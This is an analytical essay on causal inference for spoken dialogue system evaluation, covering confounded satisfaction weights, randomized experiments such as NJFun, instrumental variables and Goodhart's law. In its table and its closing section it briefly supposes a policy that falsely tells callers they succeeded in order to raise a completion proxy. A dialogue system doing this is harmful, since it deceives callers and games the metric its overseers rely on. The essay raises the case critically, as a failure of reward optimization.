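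*A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems* gives direct evidence of this from an experiment with scripted calls. Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues had 25 people make the same five calls to a version of BoRIS. A hidden operator played the prompts, including deliberate misunderstandings, and people rated the call so far after every turn. Most people lowered their rating when the system made an error, but some raised it, explaining in interviews that they had liked the help and the rephrased question that followed. An error weight estimated on a system with unhelpful recovery prompts would not hold for this one.

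Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) turned the idea of a stable relationship into a method called invariant causal prediction. It uses data from several environments, such as different dialogue systems. The method tests every set of predictors and keeps those for which the same equation, with the same distribution of errors, fits all the environments. It then selects as causes only the predictors that appear in every remaining set. If the environments hardly differ, the empty set also remains, and the method selects no causes.

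This caution depends on assumptions that dialogue systems often violate. The environment must affect satisfaction only through the measured predictors, but systems also differ in voice and wording. The basic method also assumes no hidden common causes. The approach is still useful as a warning, because an equation that changes from one system to the next is unlikely to predict satisfaction well for a new system.

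### Five measures and ten changes

The table applies these conditions to the measures in the AT&T equations. "Data" means that an experiment or a log gives direct evidence for the verdict, and "reasoning" means that the verdict follows from how the systems work.

| Measure | Two ways to move it | Likely confounders | The weight holds if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition score | Install a better recognizer; ask more yes/no questions | Experience, accent, line noise | The regression includes these but not completion, and the extra correct answers matter to callers | Recognizer: right direction, but the size depends on the starting accuracy (data). Yes/no questions: too optimistic (reasoning from the Kyoto counts) |
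| Barge-ins | Shorten prompts; stop callers from interrupting | Experience, annoyance, background noise | Interrupting itself changes satisfaction, by the same amount for every kind of interruption | Fails for both (reasoning) |
| Rejections | Accept utterances at lower confidence; tell callers what they can say | Accent, noise, unfamiliar vocabulary | Errors do not take the place of rejections, and the system responds to a rejection as before | Lower confidence: fails (reasoning). Advice: fails (data on recovery prompts) |
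| Elapsed time | Speed up the database; drop confirmations | Task difficulty, repairs | Callers mind every second equally, and dropping confirmations adds no errors | Database: right direction, uncertain size. Confirmations: uncertain direction (both reasoning) |
| Task completion | Help callers who get stuck; tell callers wrongly that they have succeeded | Task difficulty, motivation | The regression includes difficulty, and completion means actual success | Help: right direction (data), probably too large (reasoning). False reports: fails if callers find out (reasoning) |

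The best data concern speech recognition. In a second experiment that Engelbrecht and Möller analysed, 28 people used a speech-controlled home system while a human typed what they said and software added errors, with word accuracy set at 60%, 73%, 86% or 100%. Ratings fell rapidly below 73% and changed much less above it. For BoRIS, whose recognition errors were also simulated, ratings stopped improving above about 80%. This broadly agrees with the 2001 Communicator data, in which ratings were almost level for word error rates up to about 35%.

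Even if the experimenters had removed all confounding, the slope of a straight line through such data would be too small for a developer whose recognizer improves from 60% to 73% and too large for one whose recognizer improves from 86% to 95%.

None of these studies ran a comparable experiment for barge-ins, and one would be hard to run. Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues wanted to include barge-ins in their scripts but found that even a very long prompt would not make everyone interrupt. Developers of real systems have the same difficulty, because a policy can make interrupting possible or pointless but cannot set the barge-in rate without changing anything else. The Communicator equations also show that the measure's weight depends on the system. Overlapping speech was absent from the 2000 equation but had a weight of −0.15 in 2001, when more of the systems allowed callers to interrupt.

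Rejections are easier to control, because the developer sets the confidence threshold below which the system asks again. Lowering the threshold reduces rejections, but the system acts on more misheard words. Whether callers prefer this depends on how often the accepted words are wrong, which the rejection weight doesn't measure.

The scripted calls help in estimating the effect of task completion because everyone faced the same tasks, so people who failed had not chosen harder ones. Task success explained 14.8% of the variance in ratings, more than any other single feature, and 24.1% after the researchers put each person's ratings on a common scale. Failure was still tied to particular scripts, so other problems in those scripts may account for some of the effect.

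### Models that generalize to other systems

The main evidence against this pessimism about weights comes from AT&T. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000), in *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Peformance*, trained models on some dialogues and tested them on others, across two systems and across different experimental conditions and user populations. They report that the models generalized well across the two systems and call the models a first approximation to a general model. Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000), in *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, report generalization across three systems. These results would be surprising if the weights reflected only the peculiarities of one log.

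However, the same confounding can occur in more than one system's log. In the example with experience, confounding raised the weight on recognition from 0.2 to 0.5. If experienced callers to a second system are also easier to recognize and more satisfied, to the same extent, the regression gives 0.5 there too, and the first system's equation predicts ratings in the second as well as in the first. Accurate prediction on the second system therefore shows that the bias is about the same in both, but the bias may still be large. Systems from one laboratory may be especially likely to have similar confounding, because they often share a recognizer, a survey and recruiting methods.

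Differences between systems are more informative when an experimenter assigns callers to them. Suppose callers are randomly split in half between two systems that differ only in recognition, with average recognition scores one standard deviation apart. The two groups then have the same experience on average, so their average satisfaction differs by the true effect, 0.2, while the fitted weight of 0.5 predicts a difference of 0.5. A developer who compared predicted and actual averages for each system would see the error.

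Fitting one equation to both systems corrects only part of it. The slope is

w = (covariance within systems + covariance between systems) / (variance within systems + variance between systems)

Within each system, the variance of the score is 1 and its covariance with satisfaction is 0.5. Between the systems, the variance is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.05. The weight is therefore 0.55 / 1.25 = 0.44, still more than twice the true effect. If the average scores were four standard deviations apart, the weight would be 1.3 / 5 = 0.26. The experimental difference between systems must therefore be large to outweigh the confounding within each system.

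This may be why Engelbrecht and Möller got encouraging results. When their equations predicted each person's ratings from the other people's data, they explained only 20% and 24% of the variance in individual ratings. Yet the average prediction for each level of word accuracy followed the actual average closely, and so did the prediction for the synthetic voice. Because the experimenters had varied word accuracy over a wide range, much of its variation had nothing to do with the caller.

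Engelbrecht and Möller's test was still easier than the one a developer faces with a new policy. They left out one user at a time, never a whole configuration, so the data used to fit the equation always included the configuration whose average it predicted. Even so, the predictions did not reproduce the difference in ratings between the human voices, or the exact word accuracy at which ratings of the home system became positive. They also exaggerated the effect of the confirmation policy in BoRIS. Whether the system used explicit or implicit confirmation made almost no difference to actual ratings (p = 0.89), but the equation predicted a larger difference, which came close to significance (p = 0.08 for users left out of the fitting). Engelbrecht and Möller note that both results lead to the same conclusion at the usual 5% threshold, but a learning program that used the equation as its reward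 would act on the predicted difference whether or not it was significant.

Weights have carried over less well in other comparisons between systems. The two weather experiments that Hajdinjak and Mihelič analysed come close to a pure change of policy, because the only change was that a program replaced the person choosing the replies. Yet the two equations for total satisfaction have no predictor in common. "No data" replies dominated the first, while the second contained the share of system moves that checked earlier information (−0.30), elapsed time (−0.23) and kappa (0.18). Judging the new program by the first equation would have given most weight to a measure that no longer mattered. With 25 candidate predictors and about 70 users in each experiment, chance probably explains some of the difference.

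The Communicator equations changed more in size than in content between 2000 and 2001. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues found that the four factors in the 2000 equation were also the most important in 2001.

| Measure | Weight in 2000 | Weight in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Recognition of whole sentences | 0.21 (accuracy) | −0.17 (errors) |
| Task duration | −0.15 | −0.44 |
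| Length of system turns | 0.14 (duration) | 0.41 (words) |

The signs of the weights agree, since accuracy and errors are opposites. But if a policy raised completion and duration by one standard deviation each, predicted satisfaction would rise by 0.28 under the first equation and fall by 0.12 under the second. The weights are in units of each year's standard deviation, so part of the change may come from a wider spread of call lengths in 2001, when many callers planned trips with several stops. Those trips took longer and left people less satisfied, so task difficulty is also a likely confounder of duration.

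*Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts* describes the evidence on generalization as contradictory. Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller trained models on three sets of calls, to commercial transport lines, BoRIS and the home system, and tested each model on people from all three. One model trained only on the 45 transport calls made predictions that correlated at −0.24 with the actual ratings, so its predictions tended to be higher when the ratings were lower. A different kind of model trained on the same calls reached 0.32, which suggests that 45 calls were too few to learn from. Combining models raised the correlation to about 0.47 at best, which the researchers still considered too low for practical use.

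Even a model that generalizes between laboratory experiments may not generalize to calls from the public. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) compared calls to the same version of Let's Go, Pittsburgh's telephone bus information system. Recruited students made 102 of the calls from a landline in a laboratory, and members of the public made the other 200.

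| Measure | Recruited students compared with the public |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Higher (80.7% against 67%) |
| Turns per call | More |
| Barge-ins | Fewer |
| Requests for help | Fewer |
| Rejections | No significant difference |
| Recognizer's confidence | No significant difference |

Ai and colleagues suggest that the students were more patient and tried harder. The students succeeded more often even though one of their three tasks required a change of bus, which the system did not explicitly handle. The study did not compare satisfaction ratings, so it cannot show whether the weights would differ. But the developer would be fitting the weight on barge-ins to students, who seldom interrupted, and applying it to people who interrupted more often and perhaps for other reasons, such as worry about missing a bus.

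### When wrong weights still rank policies correctly

A developer who only has to choose the better of two policies doesn't need to know how much better it is. Let Δ be the list of differences between the two policies' average measures, w the fitted weights and β the true effects, assuming that the policies affect satisfaction only through those measures. The equation ranks the policies correctly if

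w·Δ and β·Δ have the same sign

where w·Δ means the sum of each weight multiplied by its difference. For the equation to be safe in general, this has to hold for every pair of policies the developer might compare.

If policies could differ in any direction, the condition would hold only if w were a positive multiple of β. Doubling every weight preserves the ranking, but inflating one weight relative to another would misrank some policies that trade one measure off against the other. If the feasible differences are limited, a weaker requirement is enough. For example, when one policy is at least as good as the other on every measure, the weights only need to have the right signs.

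It is not enough for the equation to be right about improvements over the current system. The table uses the weights from the example with experience, where the equation gives recognition a weight of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.2, and gives turns the correct weight of −0.3.

| New policy | Change in recognition | Change in turns | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions | +1.0 | +0.2 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
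| Fewer questions | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The equation correctly predicts that both policies would improve the system. But it scores the policy of asking narrow questions higher, even though callers would be slightly happier with the policy of asking fewer questions.

If the equation ranks the worse policy higher, the satisfaction lost is at most (w − β)·Δ, the error in the weights multiplied by the differences between the policies. Here only the recognition weight is wrong, by 0.3, and the policies differ by 0.6 in recognition, so the loss is at most 0.18, and it is actually 0.03. A developer therefore risks little when comparing similar policies, even with badly confounded weights, but may lose a lot when the policies are very different.

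### Uses that need only prediction

When a satisfaction predictor is used without changing the policy, a confounded weight can be better than a causal one. In the example with experience, a caller whose recognition score is one standard deviation below average has an expected satisfaction 0.5 below average. Poor recognition causes only 0.2 of that difference, and the rest reflects the caller's probable inexperience. Someone looking for unhappy callers should still use the full 0.5.

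Georgila (2024), in *Comparing Pre-Trained Embeddings and Domain-Independent Features for Regression-Based Evaluation*, gives the example of detecting a problematic dialogue while it is still going on, so that the system can transfer the caller to a human operator. Georgila trained predictors on the first half of the 2001 Communicator dialogues from each of eight systems and tested them on the rest. This test suits that purpose because the predictor will be used on the same systems that produced its training data. Georgila also suggests that words such as "start-over" and "no" can be good predictors. These words can warn an operator that something has gone wrong, even though a system that ignored requests to start over would not make users happier.

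Monitoring is another such use. If the average prediction for a phone line suddenly drops, the operator has a reason to investigate, whether the cause is a fault in the recognizer or a large number of new callers. These predictors are better suited to averages than to single calls. Georgila's best predictors that used only the dialogue text were typically off by about 1.25 points when predicting how easy people had found the task on a scale from 1 to 5. In the scripted calls, ratings of the first turn ranged from 3 to 5, although everyone had heard the same thing. A predictor that flags individual calls will therefore produce many false alarms.

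A low satisfaction prediction can flag a call, but it doesn't show whether transferring the caller to an operator would help. A caller on a very noisy line may have the lowest predicted satisfaction of the day and gain little from a transfer, because the operator will hear the same noise. Another caller with a slightly higher prediction may just be using words the system doesn't know, which an operator would understand. If operators are scarce, the developer should send them the callers who would gain most, and estimating that gain requires evidence about the effect of transfers. Once the system starts transferring calls, the developer also needs to refit the predictor, because the flagged calls will no longer end as they did in the old log.

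## Experiments and statistical designs that measure the policy's own effect

To test whether transfers help unhappy callers, a dialogue system can flag callers with low predicted satisfaction, transfer a random half of them to a human operator and keep handling the rest itself. Both groups will have about the same mix of accents, noisy lines and hard tasks, so any difference between their average ratings comes from the transfers or from chance.

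Let S(π) be the satisfaction a caller would report under policy π. Nobody can observe S(new) − S(old) for one call, because each call has only one policy. With random assignment, though, the average of this difference equals the difference between two averages that the operator can observe:

E[S(new) − S(old)] = E[S | assigned to new] − E[S | assigned to old]

This formula uses no regression weights and requires no list of confounders. The comparison can still go wrong. Transferred callers may fill the operators' queue and make each other wait, so one caller's assignment affects another's rating. A system that keeps learning from its calls gives later callers a different policy from earlier ones. And if a transfer keeps frustrated callers on the line long enough to answer the survey, the two groups' answers will come from different kinds of people.

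### Why a random policy does not make the conversation random

In *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, a draft from July 2026, the political scientists Fresh and Shin distinguish several effects that researchers often confuse. In their main example, researchers set a chatbot to be polite or rude, then assign people to it at random. Two people assigned to the rude chatbot can have very different conversations. A therapist may calm it down, while an internet troll insults it and makes it ruder.

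A phone system's policy may be to confirm every answer it recognizes with low confidence. Under this policy, a first-time caller on a busy street may hear six confirmations, while a practised caller in a quiet office may hear none. Randomizing the policy therefore doesn't randomize the number of confirmations, so it answers only some of a developer's questions.

| Effect of | Example | Does randomizing the policy identify it? |
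|---|---|---|
| The policy | Are callers happier with a system that confirms doubtful answers? | Yes |
| One action at one point in a call | After mishearing a city, should the system confirm the next answer? | Only if the system also chooses that action at random |
| A feature of the call | Do confirmations make callers happier? | No |
| Accumulated exposure | Does each further confirmation make callers happier? | No |

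Fresh and Shin give a separate proposition for each source of bias. The first concerns what they call endogenous histories. A caller's traits affect what the caller says, which becomes part of the call's history, and the system uses that history to choose its next action. The same traits also affect satisfaction. Suppose a confirmation always raises the rating by 0.3, and the system confirms more often on noisy lines.

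| Line | Calls | Calls with a confirmation | Average rating with one | Average rating without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 100 | 20 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Noisy | 100 | 80 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The average rating is 3.5 for calls with a confirmation and 3.8 for calls without one, so confirmations seem to lower satisfaction by 0.3 when they actually raise it by 0.3. Assigning the whole policy at random does not correct this, because the comparison is between calls under the same policy.

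Comparing only calls with the same history could remove this bias, but Fresh and Shin doubt that it would in practice, because a recorded history may miss traits such as how engaged the person is. This is a serious problem when the other speaker is human and can hear irritation that a transcript leaves out. A program, however, can act only on its inputs. If the log contains all of them, including confidence scores, two calls with identical histories can have different next actions only because the policy is partly random.

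Most dialogue policies contain no randomness. If a system always confirms when its confidence is below a certain level, the log contains no calls at that confidence without a confirmation to use as a comparison. Full dialogue histories are also so detailed that hardly any two calls share one. A developer can solve the first problem by adding randomness to the policy and the second by describing each history with a few features.

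Even a randomized experiment cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together. The question "Did you say Lambertville?" shows the caller what the recognizer heard, offers a chance to correct it and adds a turn. An experiment that randomizes this question measures the combined effect of all three. It cannot give a weight for "number of turns", because the extra turn never occurs without the other two.

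### NJFun's random choices

NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, was an early system that randomized its actions turn by turn. Its developers, Singh, Litman, Kearns and Walker, described the experiment in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (journal version 2002). They identified 42 situations in which either of two actions would be sensible. In some, the system could ask an open question, such as "How may I help you?", or a narrow one about a single detail. In others, it could confirm an answer or move on. These choices give about 4.4 trillion (2^42) possible policies.

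During training, the system chose between the two actions at random with equal probability. The developers collected 311 calls. Each person had six tasks, so at least 52 people must have taken part. The system began with the narrow question 155 times and the open question 156 times. Only eight situations, all near the end of a call, came up fewer than ten times.

A call earned a reward of +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time of day in the task, and −1 otherwise. Singh and colleagues counted how often each action led from one situation to another, then computed the value of each action a in each situation s:

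Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is zero until the call ends. P(s′ | s, a) is the share of times that action a in situation s led to situation s′, and the maximum is the value of the best action in s′. In each situation, the learned policy takes the action with the highest value. It began with the open question, usually asked more narrowly when it had to repeat a request, and confirmed mainly when the recognizer's confidence was low.

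Random choices protect only part of this calculation from confounding. Among callers in the same situation, those who heard a confirmation resemble those who did not. But the formula also assigns one value to each later situation, however callers got there. If callers who reach it after an open question are more experienced than those who reach it after a narrow one, they will probably do better from there, and the formula does not account for the difference. Singh and colleagues checked for this kind of error with 1,000 randomly generated policies. They compared each policy's value under the formula with the average reward in the training calls that happened to follow it. The two were positively correlated, with a best-fit slope close to 1, which suggests that the formula had no large systematic error.

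### Better completion without better ratings

The developers then tested the learned policy on 21 new users, who made 124 calls.

| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Partial credit for completion (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Recognition of the three details (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| User's verdict: good, so-so or bad (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
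| Easy to find the place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

All three measures from the log improved, although the rise in completion, the measure the policy was meant to maximize, fell just short of significance. None of the users' own ratings changed significantly. Very good and very bad ratings both became rarer, and Singh and colleagues could not explain why.

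Completion may still have a causal effect on satisfaction despite this result. A rise of 12 percentage points is about a quarter of a standard deviation for a yes-or-no measure. Even if the ELVIS weight of 0.27 were causal and applied to actual completion, satisfaction would rise by only about 0.06 standard deviations, far too little to detect with 21 test users. The result shows that a developer can substantially improve a policy's completion rate and still have no evidence that people like the system more.

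The comparison in the table is also weaker than the randomization within the training calls, because the test users came later and the developers did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The test users also met the same policy on every call and could get used to it, while the training users, as Singh and colleagues point out, may have met several. This could also explain why the learned policy did better only from the third task on. Any fixed policy may be easier for users to learn than one that keeps changing, so the learned policy may not be especially suited to experts.

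Because the training calls used random choices, they can also test policies that nobody has installed. To evaluate a policy, the developers averaged the reward over the calls in which every random choice matched it. Among policies that always confirmed, the one that always asked open questions succeeded in 7 of 11 matching calls, and the one that always asked narrow questions succeeded in 1 of 5. The learned policy succeeded in 10 of 12, or 83%, well above the 64% it later achieved with new users.

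With 12 calls, luck could explain that gap, but two biases may have contributed. The developers had chosen the learned policy because it did well in these same calls. Long calls are also underrepresented among the matches. A call with four random choices has a 1/16 chance of matching a given policy, and a call with six has a 1/64 chance. If half of a policy's calls had four choices and succeeded, and the other half had six and failed, its completion rate would be 50%, but 80% of the matching calls would be successes. Singh and colleagues call their average unbiased, which is strictly true only if all calls have the same number of choices. Doubling each matching call's weight for every random choice in it corrects for the shortage of long calls.

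### Deliberate errors that raised ratings

An experimenter can also randomize events that developers normally try to avoid, such as errors. In *Towards Personalization of Spoken Dialogue System Communication Strategies*, Gordon, Georgila and colleagues (2021) studied an assistant that controls household devices. They created eight versions by combining three traits: formal or casual language, explicit or vague confirmations, and errors or no errors. Eighteen people each used four versions, with three tasks per version, and rated the assistant from 1 to 7 after every task.

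A hidden human operator played the assistant and made the errors on purpose. In one exchange, the user asked for a speaker volume of 9 and the assistant set it to 8. The user objected, and the assistant apologized and set it to 9.

| Rating | With errors | Without errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 5.69 | 4.74 | below 0.001 |
| Personality | 5.76 | 4.94 | below 0.001 |
| Enjoyableness | 5.49 | 4.61 | 0.001 |
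| Likelihood to recommend | 5.30 | 4.48 | 0.004 |
| Intelligence | 5.67 | 5.11 | 0.022 |
| Naturalness | 5.75 | 5.42 | 0.124 |

Friendliness was also higher when the assistant made errors. Errors usually correlate with lower ratings, and earlier research cited by Gordon and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between misunderstandings and satisfaction. Gordon and colleagues suggest that people liked how quickly the assistant recovered, and that explicit confirmations showed people it had corrected the mistake. Profiles with errors and explicit confirmations had the highest average for overall quality, at 6.17. The researchers also think that occasional misunderstandings made the assistant seem more human and gave it more personality.

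Their first explanation is an example of bundled features. The operator always corrected an error on the next turn, so the experiment compared error-free calls with calls that had both an error and a quick repair, and did not measure the effect of an error alone.

The operator could also stop people from moving on until they had finished the task, which blocked one of the main ways errors reduce satisfaction. But in Williams and Young's simulated calls, people often ran out of time at the highest error level. People in the home experiment typed their requests and saw the devices change on a screen, so they could spot a mistake immediately, whereas a caller who hears the wrong train time has no screen that would reveal the error.

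Eighteen people with 12 tasks each gave at most 216 ratings, and ratings from the same person are likely to resemble each other. Gordon and colleagues do not mention adjusting for this in their analysis of variance, so their p-values may be too small. They also do not explain how they chose each person's four profiles. If generous raters happened to use more of the profiles with errors, that would explain part of the difference. The result is good evidence that errors can be harmless when repair is quick and certain, but it does not justify adding errors to a telephone system.

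### Adjusting for the caller and the history

Developers often have only a log from a system that used no randomization. They can still adjust for the caller and the dialogue history. This removes confounding if the recorded variables satisfy the back-door criterion, but developers cannot confirm this from the log alone.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested adjustment against experimental results. Twitter had run experiments on four settings, including an algorithmic timeline and a filter for low-quality notifications. In each experiment, the control group never had the setting, while the treatment group had it by default but could turn it off, and between 1% and 10% of users did. The researchers used the full experiments to estimate each setting's effect on the people who kept it. They then ignored the control groups and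 tried to recover the same effects by comparing people who kept a setting with people who turned it off, as an analyst with only a log would have to.

Each study covered millions of users. The researchers tried a simple comparison and three kinds of adjustment that used up to twelve variables, such as account age and number of tweets. For three of the settings, all the methods gave the wrong sign, implying that personalization reduced the time people spent on Twitter when it increased it. For the filter, they got the sign right but exaggerated the effect by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

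After weighting, the people who had kept a setting and those who had turned it off were similar on almost all twelve variables, so standard checks did not reveal a problem. Milli and colleagues suggest that those who changed their settings may have been heavy users in ways the variables did not capture, or may have been the few people who preferred Twitter without personalization. In either case, people's reasons for choosing a setting also affected the outcome.

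Barge-ins and requests for help resemble these settings, because the caller decides when they happen and the log does not record why. Confirmations are a better candidate for adjustment, because the developer knows the rule that triggers them. If the rule is partly random, the analyst can adjust for its inputs without needing to understand the caller.

In the crisis helpline study, Zhang and colleagues relied on this kind of knowledge when they compared counsellors only within shifts. Shifts differed a great deal; for example, thoughts of suicide came up in 28% of morning conversations and 22% of afternoon ones. Within a shift, random assignment made the average distress of the counsellors' texters equal, so the researchers did not have to measure how distressed each texter was.

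Counsellors also react to texters. A counsellor says "you're welcome" after a texter says thank you, so the phrase goes with good outcomes without causing them. The researchers therefore took habits and outcomes from separate conversations. A conversation is cut short when the texter stops replying, and these abandoned conversations averaged 20.0 messages against 28.4 for the rest, so counsellors with longer conversations had seemed much better at bringing them to a proper close. Most of that correlation disappeared after the separation, and it was no longer significant after the comparison within shifts.

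Given two counsellors on the same shift, a model based on their past habits identified the one with the better ratings 56.6% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model based on their past ratings. This supports giving more conversations to counsellors who tend to write long messages. It does not show that telling the others to write more would help, because people who write long messages may also be more attentive. Similarly, a developer who compared several existing dialogue systems in this way would learn which system to choose, but not which of its features to copy.

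### A causal model of chatbot ratings

A model can be called causal even if it doesn't describe a change that a developer could make. In *Improving Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation with a Causal Inference Model*, Le, Dai and colleagues (2023) predicted users' ratings for 128,000 conversations with a social chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. They divided the conversations into two groups according to what users had said, and defined the treatment as being in one of those groups. A neural network estimated the rating each conversation would have had in either group. The estimated average treatment effect was −0.78.

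Le and colleagues describe the treatment as the presence of negative remarks, such as insults or signs of boredom, but their formal definition also includes compliments and requests to stop. By their counts, compliments make up about 18% of the remarks that put a conversation in the treatment group, so the −0.78 is an average over remarks that probably go with very different ratings.

Even with insults alone, the number would be hard to interpret for a policy. A user who insults the chatbot is usually unhappy already, and preventing the insult would not remove the unhappiness. The researchers acknowledge that they must assume the recorded features include every confounder. They also state that conversations with any given set of features could have fallen into either group. But the features include the output of the same classifier that defines the groups, so two conversations with identical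 features always belong to the same group. The network must therefore estimate the missing rating from conversations with different features.

The model predicted users' ratings better than the alternatives, with a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the next best model and 0.22 for one that used the raw text. Le and colleagues suggest using it to detect when a conversation is going badly so that the chatbot can change the subject. Detecting these conversations requires only prediction, but an experiment would be needed to show whether changing the subject helps.

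### Several calls by the same person

If people call more than once, an analyst can compare calls from the same person. This removes the effect of every trait that stays the same between calls, including accent and a general tendency to rate generously, even if nobody has measured it. The analyst subtracts each person's average recognition score and average rating from the values for each of their calls, then runs the regression on the differences. In the example where experience raised the recognition weight from 0.2 to 0.5, this would give the correct 0.2, as long as each person's experience stayed constant.

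Anything that changes from call to call can still confound the result, and its influence can even grow. Suppose line noise varies between calls by the same person, and each unit of noise lowers the recognition score by 0.4 and directly lowers satisfaction by 0.3. Recognition scores have a total variance of 1. Differences in experience account for 0.36 of it, leaving 0.64 within each person's calls.

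| | All calls together | Within the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of recognition | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias from experience | 0.30 | 0 |
| Bias from line noise | 0.12 / 1 = 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.64 = 0.19 |
| Weight | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The comparison within people removes the larger bias, but noise causes a greater share of the remaining variation in recognition scores, so the bias from noise rises from 0.12 to 0.19. The weight is still almost twice the causal effect.

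Experience is not really constant either. Levow's novices made fewer errors as they went on, so an analyst should at least include the number of earlier calls. The method also leaves out everyone who calls only once. People who give up after one bad call may be the ones who mind recognition errors most, in which case the within-person weight would be too small for callers as a whole.

### Policy assignment as an instrument

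A developer who has randomized policies may want to know more than which one won. To predict the effect of future policies, it would help to know how much recognition itself matters. Economists estimate such effects with an instrument, which is something that changes the measure, has no common cause with satisfaction, and affects satisfaction only through that measure. With a random assignment to policy 0 or policy 1 as the instrument, the estimate is

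β = (S₁ − S₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

where S₁ and S₀ are the average ratings under the two policies and A₁ and A₀ are the average recognition scores.

Milli and colleagues used this method to get the correct answers for their Twitter comparison. Since some people in the treatment group had turned the setting off, the researchers divided the difference between the groups by the share who had kept it on. A phone system could measure the effect of an optional help message in the same way. If the system offers help to a random half of callers, 30% of them accept, and average satisfaction is 0.12 higher in that half than in the other, the help raises satisfaction by 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4 for those who accept. This assumes that the offer has no effect on callers who decline it. If the offer annoys them, 0.4 is too low.

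Dialogue policies usually fail the requirement that they affect satisfaction by only one route. In the first ELVIS experiment, narrow questions raised recognition scores without significantly changing satisfaction, so the formula would give recognition an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the narrow questions also added turns. In the invented example with the same trade-off, a policy that raised recognition and turns by 1 each lowered satisfaction by 0.1. Using that policy as the instrument would give recognition an effect of −0.1, when the true effect is 0.2.

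Randomly assigning callers to two speech recognizers under the same policy would be a better instrument for recognition, if the recognizers were equally fast. It would estimate the total effect of recognition on satisfaction, including the part that comes through task completion. Walker and colleagues proposed testing a better recognizer, which comes close to this design.

Another solution is to randomize more policies. Suppose a developer compares the current policy with one that asks narrow questions and one that asks fewer questions, and finds these differences:

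| New policy | Change in recognition | Change in turns | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.10 |
| Fewer questions | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.17 |

If satisfaction depends on the policy only through recognition and turns, and the effects are linear, the two effects must satisfy

1.0·β_A + 1.0·β_T = −0.10

0.4·β_A − 0.3·β_T = 0.17

Solving the equations gives β_A = 0.2 for recognition and β_T = −0.3 for turns, the true effects in the example. The developer gets them without measuring experience. Each additional measure requires at least one more policy, and the policies have to change the measures in different proportions. A system like NJFun, with 42 random choices, could provide many such comparisons, but each choice would change the averages only slightly.

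The estimates are very imprecise when the policy changes recognition only slightly. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1 and a policy raises recognition by a quarter of a standard deviation, the developer would need about 20,000 rated calls to estimate the effect of recognition to within 0.11. The ordinary regression in the example with experience reached that precision with 219 calls, but its estimate was centered on the wrong value. A developer who needs only the effect of the new policy can compare the average ratings directly. This takes about 1,300 calls for the same precision and works regardless of how the policy affects satisfaction.

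## What happens when a policy is optimized against confounded weights

Measuring the effect of each action by experiment can take thousands of rated calls. A learning program needs fewer ratings if it tries many actions and keeps those that raise the satisfaction predicted by a fitted formula. But this requires much more accurate weights than comparing two designs does. The program that learned a policy for ELVIS had 1,062,882 policies to choose from, and a search that large tends to favour policies whose predicted satisfaction is too high.

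Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a Goodhart effect, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. For a dialogue system, the goal is callers' satisfaction and the proxy is the formula's prediction.

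"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" distinguishes four. Regressional Goodhart occurs because choosing the option with the highest proxy value also favours options that scored high by luck, so the chosen option is usually worse than it looks. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The other two are causal and adversarial Goodhart.

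### Causal Goodhart in a dialogue system

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, such as installing a policy to raise recognition scores. Picking out recorded calls with high scores is not an intervention, because it doesn't change the calls. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "regulator" for the person or organization that intervenes, and they describe three cases that differ in which variable the regulator changes.

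In a shared cause intervention, the regulator changes something that affects both the proxy and the goal. For example, an operator could train every caller to use the system. In the earlier example with experience, the fitted weight on recognition was 0.5 and its causal effect was 0.2. If training brought all callers to the same high level of experience, ratings would rise. But experience would no longer differ between callers, so a regression on the new calls would give recognition a weight of 0.2, and the old formula would exaggerate the differences in ratings between calls.

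The old formula would also undervalue the training. One more unit of experience raises the recognition score by 0.6 and satisfaction by 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.62. The formula has no term for experience, so it predicts a gain of only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A program that maximized the formula might therefore pass over the training for something less useful.

In an intermediary intervention, the goal affects the proxy through a third variable, and the regulator changes that variable. Suppose the developer's goal is to give callers correct information, and the proxy is perceived completion. Correct information leads callers to believe they have succeeded, and that belief leads them to say so on the survey. A policy that ends every call with "You're all set" changes the belief directly. Perceived completion rises, but it depends less on whether the information was correct.

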